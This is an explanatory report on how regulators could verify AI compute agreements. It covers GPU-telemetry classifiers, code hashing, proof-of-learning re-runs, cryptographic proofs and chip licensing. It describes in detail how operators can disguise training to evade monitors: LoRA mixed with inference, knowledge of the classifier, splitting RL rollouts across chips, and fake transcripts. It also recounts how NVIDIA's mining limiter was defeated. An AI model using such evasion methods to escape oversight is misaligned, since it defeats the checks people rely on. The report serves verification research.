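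Language models reading long prompts were especially hard to separate from training. They process many tokens together, as the forward pass of training does, and their arithmetic intensity was almost identical. Some image models also fell within the training range when they processed large batches. Rahman and Tajdari chose difficult cases, so the 35 percent overlap doesn't estimate how often the two would be confused in a real data center. But it is a good reason to look at how readings change over time, since a single value can't show whether a backward pass follows the forward pass.

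### How well it works

Across all nine GPU models, the classifier labeled 98.2 percent of windows correctly. It caught 98.9 percent of training windows (recall), and 97.4 percent of the windows it flagged were training (precision). It wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of windows of permitted work (the false-positive rate), or about one in 33.

The paper presents these results as a baseline on undisguised work, but they cover 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so they must include most of the disguised ones. The classifier did even better on undisguised runs alone, making no mistakes on new runs when it had examples from all nine GPU models. When Rahman and Tajdari tested it on a GPU model they had left out of its training, it was still at least 99.4 percent accurate.

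To get this result, a regulator needs to train its classifier on telemetry from a varied set of chips. Classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often fell below 50 percent on data-center chips. The precision figure also depends on how common training is. Most of the runs in this collection were training, so alarms would be less trustworthy in a data center where training is rare.

The largest uncertainty about false alarms concerns ordinary chatbot service. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they didn't test inference for many users at once, which is the workload a company with ten thousand chips would most likely declare. They measured their false-positive rate on simpler jobs. Real traffic might be easier to recognize because requests arrive irregularly, or harder because many different things happen at once, so a verifier would have to test the classifier on real traffic before relying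 on it.

### Five rounds of disguise

Rahman and Tajdari next ran five rounds in which they invented ways to disguise training, tested them against the current classifier, and then retrained the classifier with the new examples. By the end, they had 20 families of disguise.

Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. This result is of limited use to a verifier, because a cheater is unlikely to provide examples of a new disguise. Rahman and Tajdari therefore also ran a leave-one-strategy-out test, training the classifier on other disguises and testing it on a family it had no examples of.

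| Round | Kind of disguise | Caught by the classifier from before the round | Caught after retraining on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how hard the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combining disguises on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading disguised work over several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
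| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The average detection rate on unseen families was 95.2 percent for the 18 in the first four rounds and 92.2 percent for all 20, including the two from the last round. Gargiulo and Kulp give the average for all 20 as 98.2 percent, but that is the accuracy on the pooled runs. The improvement from the first round to the fourth suggests that training the classifier on some disguises helps it detect others.

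Averaging over the 20 families of disguise overstates how well a verifier would detect a determined operator. The average weights every family equally, but such an operator would test several disguises on its own chips and use the most effective one. Five families had detection rates below 90 percent, and the lowest rate was 42.6 percent.

In that worst family, the cheater knows how the classifier works, mixes training with a lot of inference, and uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves most of a model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so the optimizer update requires much less computation and leaves a shorter trace. Developers commonly use it to adjust finished models. A rule against removing a model's safeguards would have to account for this disguise, but a rule about training new frontier models from scratch might not, because LoRA restricts how much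 a model can change.

Rahman and Tajdari call the last round a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. In practice, a cheater may not need to steal it. Rahman and Tajdari have released their own classifier and invited others to attack it, and a state that lets a rival monitor its data centers will probably also want to inspect the monitoring software for hidden functions. Keeping the classifier on the verifier's own computer would help protect it, but the operator could still train a similar one on telemetry from similar chips.

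A verifier can still combine results from many windows, because the classifier judges windows of a few seconds to a minute and a frontier run lasts for months. If it catches each 30-second window of the hardest disguise with a probability of 42.6 percent, it would flag about 51 of the 120 windows in an hour. At the overall false-positive rate, it would flag about four for permitted work, so the two would be easy to tell apart.

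This calculation assumes that the misses are random, and they may not be. If a disguise works perfectly for one model and fails for another, the first could run for a year without raising more alarms than usual. The 42.6 percent is an average over three variants of the disguise, so it doesn't show whether the misses are random or depend on the model. Longer test runs would give better evidence of this.

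The classifier also depends on its makers to think of disguises before cheaters do. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trains a detector only on the work that the operator has declared. Anything that looks different raises an alarm, so the verifier doesn't need examples of disguised training, though it does need a complete and honest recording of the declared work.

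### What disguise costs

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a cheater would have to dilute the training with other work or leave chips idle, and that this would be too expensive at frontier scale. But they didn't measure how much their disguises slowed training. Gargiulo and Kulp measured this for four comparable disguises and found that training speed fell by 28 to 69 percent. With a 69 percent drop, a run would take a little over three times as long.

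That delay is a serious problem for a company racing its competitors, but it is far shorter than the hundredfold delay that Scher and Thiergart want for an international agreement. A state with three times as many chips as it needs could avoid the shorter delay altogether.

Mixing training with inference may waste less compute than these figures suggest. In the experiments, the added inference served only as a disguise. A company with a popular chatbot could instead mix training with the inference its customers pay for, which would waste nothing. The training would still be slower on each chip, but the company could spread it over more of the chips that serve its customers.

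### Larger clusters

Disguises were least effective when training ran on several GPUs, where detection rates were at least 99.6 percent. This is encouraging because nobody can train a frontier model on one chip. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the high detection rates to traffic between chips, which have to keep combining their results when they train together. That traffic gives a cheater one more pattern to hide.

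Their explanation is plausible but goes beyond the measurements. They say the classifier learned to recognize traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA's GPUs, but none of the nine counters measures that connection. The classifier must have responded to the traffic's side effects on other readings, such as pauses in the chip's activity or changes in power.

The four families with several GPUs also came from the fourth round, before Rahman and Tajdari let the attacker examine the classifier. The high detection rates therefore apply to cheaters who don't know how the classifier works. No machine in the study had more than eight GPUs, while a frontier cluster has tens of thousands. The largest model they trained had 70 billion weights. They expect training to remain recognizable in bigger systems because chips still have to communicate, though the connections between separate servers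 differ from those inside one.

All the disguises used PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building AI models. A cheater who writes code closer to the hardware could control the timing of individual operations and might produce disguises that PyTorch can't. Rahman and Tajdari tested only NVIDIA chips, so their results don't cover AMD GPUs, Huawei GPUs, or Google's own AI chips. A state that wants to escape monitoring might have skilled programmers and domestically made chips, in which case the tests would cover neither its code nor its hardware.

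The detection rates also depend on genuine readings, and today's software can't guarantee that an operator hasn't falsified them. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari found that the GPU's power readings rose and fell with those of a smart plug. This supports the accuracy of the counters but doesn't protect them from tampering. Monfared and colleagues instead assume that the machine can't be trusted, and look for signs of activity in timing and memory behavior that might still be usable.

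### When training consists mostly of inference

Even a classifier that perfectly separated training from inference would be of limited use if that distinction stopped matching what regulators care about. Reinforcement learning, which gives many recent reasoning models much of their ability, is already making the two harder to distinguish. During this training, a model writes many attempts, called rollouts, at a problem. A program or another model scores them, and an optimizer update then makes successful answers more likely.

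Generating rollouts is inference, since the weights stay the same until the update. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that developers use the same software to generate rollouts as to serve customers. They cite measurements in which rollouts took about 70, 85 and more than 90 percent of each training step's time. In their own, smaller test, the share was 49 to 58 percent and rose with the length of the answers.

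*Beyond Repeated Sampling* contains a more extreme case. One training step took about 413 seconds. Generating and scoring the model's attempts took about 385 of those seconds, and updating the weights took only about 10. A monitor that checked at one random moment during the step would have had roughly a 2 percent chance of catching the update.

These long stretches of inference are a problem for a classifier that judges 30 seconds at a time. *SortedRL* reports that generating one set of rollouts with a leading 32-billion-parameter reasoning model takes 15 to 20 minutes, which fills 30 to 40 consecutive windows. A classifier that correctly labels each window as inference would still mislead the verifier about the job's purpose. Rahman and Tajdari's list of training runs doesn't include any reinforcement learning, so their detection rates don't cover this case.

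Reinforcement learning may have a recognizable pattern on a longer timescale. Some answers are much longer than others, and Gholipour and colleagues describe chips that finish early and then sit idle until the last answer is complete. The load would taper off, an update would follow, and all the chips would start again together. A classifier using hour-long windows might detect this cycle. But developers already have a reason to smooth it out, because idle chips waste money, and many newer systems let answer generation and updates overlap.

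A developer can also put the rollouts and the updates on different chips. Most of the chips would then run only inference, and a monitor on any of them would find no training. These chips would still receive new weights after every update or every few updates, whereas a chatbot server can keep the same weights for weeks. A verifier could look for these transfers, but it would need information about the contents of memory or network traffic that the nine counters don't provide.

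Inference can take up a very different share of a job's time than of its arithmetic. By the standard estimate, a model with N parameters uses 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on it. If the developer trains once on every token in the rollouts, the updates account for three-quarters of the operations. They may still take only a small part of the time, because text generation is slowed by chips waiting for memory. A legal threshold set in operations would therefore cover more of such a run than a classifier's count of training hours would suggest. The balance changes if the developer discards many of the rollouts or uses other models to score them.

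Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, examined how much of the learning depends on the original updates. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning and saved all the rollouts. They then took the untrained starting model and trained it to imitate the saved answers, without marking which were correct.

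Training the starting model on only the last batch of rollouts, 0.1 percent of the total, brought it to within one percentage point of the final model on three tests. On a set of logic puzzles, the gap shrank from 71.9 points to 0.9. A smaller model needed the last 50 batches to get equally close on math problems. Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into finding better answers rather than learning from them.

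The starting model could not have produced those answers by itself, so someone had to carry out the full run first, including its updates. Once the answers exist, another developer can gain most of the benefit with a far smaller training job. A verifier that monitors only the data center running the second job will find a short period of fine-tuning and no sign of the much larger run. Sheng and colleagues worked with models of at most four billion weights, so the shortcut may be less effective for frontier models.

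Inference can also make a system more capable without any training. Gholipour and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 improved when it had more computation to work through a problem. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* has a model try each problem 128 times. A laboratory under a training ban could use its chips for longer reasoning and more attempts with the models it already has. Even if a classifier correctly reported no training, its output would not show how capable the resulting system was.

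## Can a monitor establish what code is running?

Inspecting a job's code is more direct than classifying its telemetry, since a program that trains a model has to contain instructions for training it. But a verifier with access to the code still needs to make three checks, because an operator can pass two of them and still break the rule. The verifier must check that the source code obeys the rule, that the program on the machines came from that source, and that nothing else is running alongside it.

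### Does the source code obey the rule?

Source code is the text that programmers write, which other software translates into instructions for a chip. Experts who read a training program's source code can learn what kind of model it builds, how it changes the weights and where it looks for data. They may well miss something that the operator has hidden, because a training program draws on libraries with millions of lines of code, and the forbidden part could be in any of them. Most security vulnerabilities in Linux, a widely used operating system, are presumably honest mistakes, yet Baker and colleagues note that over 1,000 came to light in recent years even though people have scrutinized the code for decades.

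Automated tools work faster. Static analysis examines a program without running it, for example by searching for functions that update weights. Dynamic analysis runs the program on test inputs, so it can miss behavior that only other inputs trigger. Formal verification, the most ambitious method, proves mathematically that a program always behaves in a certain way. Baker and colleagues consider it difficult for complex software and expect it to restrict how developers write their code, though they think progress in AI may reduce the labor.

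Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits all such tools. No procedure can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program's behavior has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will update a model's weights. Adding a single weight update to the end of a program that does no training creates a new program that updates the weights only if the original finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any such program ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that in every case.

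The theorem still leaves room for code review. It rules out a checker that is right about every program, but allows one that sometimes answers "can't tell". A verifier could reject any program that gets this answer, so the operator would have to write code simple enough to check.

Baker and colleagues suggest a rule of this kind for training code. The code would have to follow the standard form of gradient descent, the method that developers use to train nearly all large models:

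g_i = ∇L(f(W_i, X_i))

W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i)

W_i stands for the weights at step i, X_i for a batch of data, f for the model and L for a measure of its error. The gradient g_i describes how the error would change with each weight, and the update rule u uses the gradients so far to calculate the change in the weights. The operator would submit these parts as separate functions, and the verifier would supply the program that connects them. The verifier could also substitute its own calculation of the gradient and limit the update rule to, for example, 10,000 characters, which leaves little room to hide anything. It could then focus on checking the model function. Companies optimize their training code heavily, so they might have to submit a second version that shows how fast the real one runs.

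AI code is hard to review even when nobody has hidden anything. PyTorch can both train models and run finished ones, so the presence of training functions on a machine is weak evidence that it is being used for training. Reinforcement learning involves training and running a model in the same job. Many facts that matter to a regulator, such as the size of a training run, aren't in the code. By the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token, training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the threshold in the old US executive order. The two runs could use the same source code with different numbers in a settings file.

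The data makes a similar difference, since the same program can learn from novels or from gene sequences. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) observes that training for social benefit and training for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. A thorough review therefore has to cover the data and often the weights, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

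Baker and colleagues list a harder version of the task among the open problems in verification. In this version, the verifier has trustworthy system software on the chips, with access to their memory and the low-level programs they run. It must still confirm that these programs do what the operator declared, and find the model and data in memory, even if the operator has obfuscated them (deliberately made them hard to understand). In the solution they sketch, the operator declares whether the job is training or inference and which memory locations hold the weights and data. The system software then compares the declaration with the structure of the code and the movement of data between chips. Checking only what leaves the cluster isn't enough, because an operator could encode a trained model in harmless-looking files. Baker and colleagues don't offer a tested method for catching an operator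 who designs code to pass these checks.

A regulator also needs the legal right to see the code. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to general-purpose AI models, including their source code, to evaluate them. The Commission can do this to check compliance when the information it has already requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It must state its reasons and set a deadline. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers that refuse access. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

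With this access, the Commission's experts could check whether a data filter that the company describes actually exists, or estimate a run's computation from its settings. Such an estimate would be useful because the Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risks. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that enforcement of this threshold currently depends on what developers report about themselves. But the experts would be reading a copy supplied by the provider, and if the company had trained its model with different code, the copy might not reveal it. The Act also punishes misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information, which gives a company with European customers a good reason to be honest, but not a foreign government running its own data center.

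### Did the running program come from that source?

A program called a compiler translates source code into an executable file that a chip can run, and an operator could show inspectors one set of source files and compile another. A verifier can check whether two executables are identical by comparing their cryptographic hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from each file's contents. The common hash function SHA-256 turns "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 characters beginning d7a8fbb3. Adding a period to the end of the sentence produces a hash beginning ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes are very good evidence that the files are identical.

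An inspector can check an operator's executable by compiling the approved source code and comparing the hashes of the two files. If the hashes match, the files are the same. But many compilers write the date or a folder name into the executable, so an honest operator who compiled the same source a day earlier might get a different hash. The inspector couldn't tell from the hash whether the difference was a date or a hidden function.

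Reproducible builds solve this problem. Both sides use the same version of the compiler with the same options, and remove dates and other accidental differences, so the same source always produces exactly the same file. They still have to trust the compiler, because a tampered one could add a hidden function to a program compiled from clean source code.

In *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mittelsteadt (2021) combines hashing with inspections. The report concerns military systems, such as a drone that must not use force without a human decision. No state is likely to let a rival read all of a drone's software, so Mittelsteadt divides the software into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which remain secret. Inspectors have to assume that a quarantine zone contains AI.

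The software that releases weapons would be in a verification zone. Inspectors would read it and trace where its commands can come from. If a command can come from a quarantine zone, they can't rule out that an AI sent it. A small program at the boundary could block such commands, and inspectors could examine that program closely without reading everything behind it. After the inspection, they would hash the approved code, keep the hash, and compare it with a new one on their next visit. Keeping the hash gives away no secrets because nobody can reconstruct the code from it. Mittelsteadt also imagines a device on the drone that would periodically hash the code and broadcast the result.

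This division into zones suits drones better than data centers. Weapons-release software is a small part of a drone, and a state can keep its most secret technology elsewhere. In a data center, the verifier needs to check the training code, data and weights, which are also what the operator most wants to protect.

Hashing has another weakness in AI, because much of a job's behavior depends on things outside the main program. Developers write most AI programs as Python text, which a program called an interpreter reads and runs. The interpreter's hash is the same whatever text it reads. Hashing the text as well helps, but the text may load its settings from another file. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. In ordinary gradient descent, a rate of zero leaves the weights unchanged and a rate of 0.0001 trains the model, but the program's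 hash is the same for both.

| What the verifier hashes | What can still change the work |
|---|---|
| The Python interpreter | The program it reads |
| The interpreter and the program | Libraries and settings |
| All of these, with libraries and settings | Data, starting weights and code that the software generates during the job |

A verifier can hash the data and starting weights too, but then the operator needs new approval for every routine change. Some inputs, such as users' questions, don't exist until the job is running. Some AI software also compiles code for the chip during the job, so there is no finished file to hash beforehand.

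All these comparisons assume the reported hash is true. An operator who controls the machine knows the approved hash and can report it no matter what the machine is running. The verifier therefore has to calculate the hash on equipment it trusts or rely on attestation by the chip.

### Is anything else running?

Even a truthful hash of one program doesn't rule out a second program on the same machine or on another. The operating system can list every running program, but the operator controls the operating system and could falsify the list. A verifier could instead require the operator to declare all its work, then check that the declarations are true and that the declared work accounts for all the chips. The verifier can check the declarations by repeating randomly chosen parts of the work.

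Shavit adapts a method for this from "proof of learning", which researchers invented to help developers prove that they had trained a model. During training, the developer keeps a transcript containing the settings, the data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The verifier later picks random pairs of neighboring checkpoints. For each pair, it starts from the earlier checkpoint, trains for the same k steps on the recorded data, and compares the result with the later one:

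‖W_{i+k} − W′_{i+k}‖ < ε

W_{i+k} is the saved checkpoint, W′_{i+k} is the repeated result, and ε is the largest difference the verifier will accept. Some tolerance is necessary because rounding differences make even honest repetitions diverge. Shavit would run the repetition on a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that is disconnected from outside networks. The verifier would learn whether the transcript passed without seeing the model or the data.

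The verifier doesn't have to repeat the whole run. If a fraction f of the segments between checkpoints is false, one random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − f. The chance that n independent checks find at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

For f = 1 percent and n = 300, this gives 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent.

| False share of segments | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance |
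|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks hardly depends on the length of the run, but the share of the training they repeat depends on how often the developer saves a checkpoint. If checkpoints divide the run into 10,000 segments, 300 checks repeat 3 percent of the training, compared with 30 percent for 1,000 segments. But frequent checkpoints take a lot of storage. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put one copy of a model with 405 billion weights at about 810 gigabytes, so 10,000 copies would fill about 8,100 terabytes. Shavit points out that checkpoints may also have to include the optimizer's internal data, which would take more storage.

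The formula assumes that a check always recognizes a false segment. If a check recognizes one only half the time, 300 checks have a 78 percent chance of finding a false segment when 1 percent of the segments are false. Checks do much worse against a record that joins parts of different runs, because such a record may be false only at the join. If one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks have about a 3 percent chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also testing every segment with methods that take little compute, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the weights.

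A transcript that passes the re-run but doesn't describe what happened is a more difficult problem. Researchers have already fooled the original proof-of-learning method with such transcripts. Shavit's task is harder, because the operator knows the true history of the run and may be willing to use more computing on the fake than on the run itself. He wants a protocol that takes little computing to check and provably takes a lot to fake, but he leaves its design to future work. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still described the available methods as heuristic.

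Several defenses make faking harder. The verifier can require the starting weights to come from a known random-number generator and the data to be in a random order. It can also test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it was just trained on, as real models tend to do. Baker and colleagues report only limited experiments with these defenses. A random data order cannot be used with reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data as it learns, so the method is weakest for a kind of training that has become very important.

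Exact repetition would allow a much smaller ε. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that forcing a chip cluster to produce identical results each time slowed training of a 7-billion-weight model by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. For inference, a verifier can rerun a random sample of prompts. It can reproduce the outputs exactly if it knows the hardware, software versions and weights, how the operator divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together.

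The verifier chooses every segment it repeats from the operator's own declarations, so it has no chance of selecting an undeclared run, however many segments it repeats. The f in the formula is the false share of declared work and excludes any work the operator left out.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements. It too distinguishes auditing declared training runs, which catches false declarations afterward, from verifying chip activity, which catches prohibited work as it happens. Only three of the sets include re-running declared work, while seven include on-site inspectors.

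Shavit's plan for catching undeclared runs relies on the chips. Their firmware would hash the weights in memory at random moments, and the operator would have to produce a matching transcript for every hash. An undeclared run would leave hashes that match no transcript. Inspectors would visit a random selection of chips to read the hashes and look for tampering. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations among ten million chips, Shavit calculates that inspectors would have to check about 6,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching it within 30 days. The plan works only if the operator can't alter the firmware. It would also excuse some of an operator's chips from monitoring, because Shavit found no straightforward way to tell AI training from exempt work such as climate modeling.

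Re-running declared work can also help account for compute by showing how much chip time that work needs. An operator with undeclared work to hide therefore has a reason to exaggerate what it declares, for example by including unnecessary calculations that it never performed. Baker and colleagues expect this padding to be especially difficult to counter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier instead hash and timestamp all traffic entering and leaving a data center. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic.

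### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

Unlike re-running, a cryptographic proof doesn't require machines that both sides trust, because its security rests on mathematics. The operator performs a calculation and produces a file showing that the result is correct. A false result has only a negligible chance of passing the check. With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns that the result is correct but nothing else about the weights or other private data.

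A check on matrix multiplication shows how somebody can confirm a calculation without repeating it. Suppose an operator states that C is the product of two large matrices, A and B. The verifier picks a random list of numbers r and checks whether:

A(Br) = Cr

This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a list, which is far less work than multiplying two large matrices. If both sides use whole-number arithmetic modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime. Practical proof systems apply related ideas to the whole model. They also require the operator to publish a kind of fingerprint of the weights in advance, so that it can't switch models later.

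A proof takes little computation to check but a lot to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, give several reasons. AI chips are fast because they work with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas many proofs need exact arithmetic with numbers of about 256 bits. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one step of LoRA fine-tuning on a model with 7 billion weights, the proof needs about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

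*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving a calculation cryptographically usually takes at least 1,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself. Newer systems have reduced this for inference. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of a model with 32 billion weights in 41 to 50 times the time needed to compute that output, at a cost of about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. The operator also has to run a whole-number version of the model, which chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions.

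Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights. It works on a model with about 400 billion weights, which uses about 16 billion of them for each token. By default, each proof covers only one new token. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model scores on text that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights.

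| System | What one proof covers | Reported cost | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights | About 13 minutes | Yes |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step on a model with 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes, about 1,000 times the step itself | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | The score of a finished model with 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the operations measured | Yes |
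| Sable | A sequence of 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | By default, the token that follows a passage of 1,024 | About 9 seconds per passage, in batches of 24 | Yes |

Anchuri and colleagues offer a check that requires much less computation. It follows a few random paths through the model's calculations and takes milliseconds, but it mainly detects the use of a substantially different model, and it reveals some of the model's internal values.

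A data center could use proofs of inference to support a claim that it is serving an approved model. Checking compliance with rules about large training runs would require proofs of training, which are much further from practical use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a whole run would multiply the computing required by about 500,000. On the same hardware, a 90-day run would then take more than 120,000 years. Proving only a random sample of steps would take less computing, but perhaps still too much. If proving a step takes 1,000 times as much computing as the step itself, proving 300 steps out of 100,000 would take three times as much computing as the entire run.

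Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by ignoring the training process. Their proof can show that a model reaches a certain score, which would suit a rule about what models can do. It can't show how much computing the developer used or what data the model learned from.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that proofs of training can become practical. In their design, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and the training procedure beforehand, and publishes hashes of intermediate results during the run. An auditor then picks steps at random. The developer repeats those steps and proves that the results match the earlier hashes, so only selected calculations need a proof. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, not counting the cost of producing the proofs. They haven't built the system. They list thirteen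 problems to solve first, and expect a proof of concept to take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include many of the largest current models.

Even this design needs evidence from outside the operator's control. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a developer who supplied every hash could invent a consistent set for calculations that never took place. They therefore propose that the auditor install its own device to record traffic between servers. The device wouldn't record traffic between chips inside a server, and a valid proof would still cover only the run the developer had declared.

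## Can software stop chips from doing forbidden work?

After a monitor detects forbidden training, someone or something still has to stop it. Software can stop it at several points, from a cloud provider's account system down to circuits on the chip. Who controls the restriction matters most at each point, because an operator who controls it can turn it off.

| Restriction | What it blocks | How it decides | What an operator must control to remove it |
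|---|---|---|---|
| Quota or suspension | Access to chips | By a number of chips, or a finding that the customer broke the rules | The provider's account and scheduling software |
| License terms | Nothing directly | The vendor or a court interprets the contract | Nothing, since it can ignore the terms |
| Driver limit | Certain operations, or speed above a set level | By rules in the driver | The operating system that contains the driver |
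| Firmware limit | The same, at a lower layer | By rules in the firmware | The manufacturer's signing key, or a flaw in the chip's checks |
| License the chip must renew | All work after an allowance runs out | By whether an issuer has signed a new license | The issuer's signing key, or the circuits that check the license |

### Quotas, suspensions and contracts

Large cloud companies limit how many GPUs each account can start, and a new customer often has to ask before it can start any. The company can enforce this quota without knowing what the customer is running. With a quota of 2,000 of the chips in the earlier worked example, a customer running them at 40 percent utilization could reach only about a sixteenth of the old executive order's threshold in 90 days.

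Suspending a customer who already has machines requires a judgment about the work, and mistakes do more harm than they do in monitoring. If a provider suspended customers after a single flag, an innocent customer would have about a 98 percent chance of losing its machines within an hour, assuming the classifier had the false-positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured and its false alarms were independent. The provider would have to wait for a pattern of flags and have a person review it.

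By then the customer may have copied its partly trained weights to another site. If it was suspended on day 72 of a 90-day run, it could finish the run there in 18 days on similar machines. None of this restrains a company that trains in its own data center, because that company runs the account system.

A chip vendor can also use contracts to restrict how companies use hardware they own. At the end of 2017, NVIDIA changed the license for its GeForce consumer card drivers to forbid their use in data centers, except for blockchain processing such as cryptocurrency mining. The drivers still worked in data centers, but NVIDIA could enforce the terms by suing or by withholding support and future sales. Those are serious threats to a company that wants next year's chips, but a state that has already stockpiled the chips it needs can ignore them.

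### Limits in drivers and firmware

Every job reaches the GPU through the driver, so the driver can refuse some operations or slow them down. NVIDIA's drivers for consumer cards, for example, limit how many videos a card can encode at once. But whoever manages the operating system, often the tenant, can install a different driver.

Firmware is harder to replace, because many modern chips accept only firmware digitally signed by the manufacturer. (Secure boot relies on the same kind of check.) To remove a limit in the firmware, an operator would have to obtain the manufacturer's signing key or find a flaw in how the chip checks signatures.

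Either kind of limit still needs a rule for recognizing forbidden work, and a good rule is hard to write because training and inference consist mostly of the same matrix multiplications. An inspector can investigate a classifier's false alarm, but a driver that made the same mistake would slow a paying customer's job, perhaps without anyone knowing why.

NVIDIA has tried to restrict one class of workload this way. In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, it announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would run at about half speed when mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency then mined with GPUs. The company wanted to leave more cards for gamers. The driver would detect features of the mining algorithm, and NVIDIA said that the driver, chip and firmware authenticated one another to prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

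The limiter worked for less than a month. In March, NVIDIA confirmed that it had lifted the restriction on some cards by mistake. In May, it extended a revised limiter to more cards. By August, miners had recovered about 70 percent of the full speed on those cards, and by May 2022 they had recovered all of it. Ethereum ended mining that September.

NVIDIA had several advantages that an AI regulator would lack. It designed the chip, the firmware and the driver, and it had to recognize only one published algorithm, which miners couldn't change without producing invalid results. A developer can change a training program's timing, number format and even its method and still train a model. Even so, hobbyists and small software companies, with far fewer resources than a state, defeated NVIDIA's limiter.

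Data-center chips differ from gaming cards in ways that help whoever imposes the limit. Millions of people owned the gaming cards, and any of them could remove the limiter at home and profit from it. Data-center chips sit in far fewer buildings, belong to companies that depend on the vendor, and are useful for frontier training only when thousands work together, so freeing a single chip gains very little. The limiter's failure is therefore good evidence that a vendor's software restriction can fail even when the vendor controls every layer, but weak evidence about how long a similar restriction would last in an inspected data center.

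A year of slower mining may still have helped NVIDIA, which only needed to get through a shortage, but the restrictions in an AI agreement would need to last much longer.

### Licenses that a chip must renew

A chip could stop all work unless someone keeps renewing its license to run, which would avoid the need to recognize forbidden work. Writers on AI governance call this offline licensing because the chip doesn't need a network connection. The operator can bring it the license in a file.

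Ansari describes a design by James Petrie in which many small security blocks on the chip each control some of its essential circuits. A license for such a block would work roughly like this:

1. The block generates a random number, and the operator passes it to the license issuer.
2. The issuer signs the number together with a usage allowance, using a private key.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has stored permanently on the chip.
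4. The allowance falls with each computation. When it reaches zero, the block shuts off its circuits.

An old license won't work again because the random number will have changed. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100. Spreading the blocks across the chip prevents any single failure from removing the restriction, but it also leaves them without a protective enclosure.

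Another design puts the controls in a single separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. All the chip's traffic would pass through that processor, and nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip. The cheapest option is to add license limits to the performance counters that H100s already have. Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined adversary, because firmware can access those counters and engineers designed them for debugging. He would use it only for domestic rules with cooperative providers.

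None of these licensing systems exists yet. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. Operators would keep buying chips without it during those five and a half to eight years.

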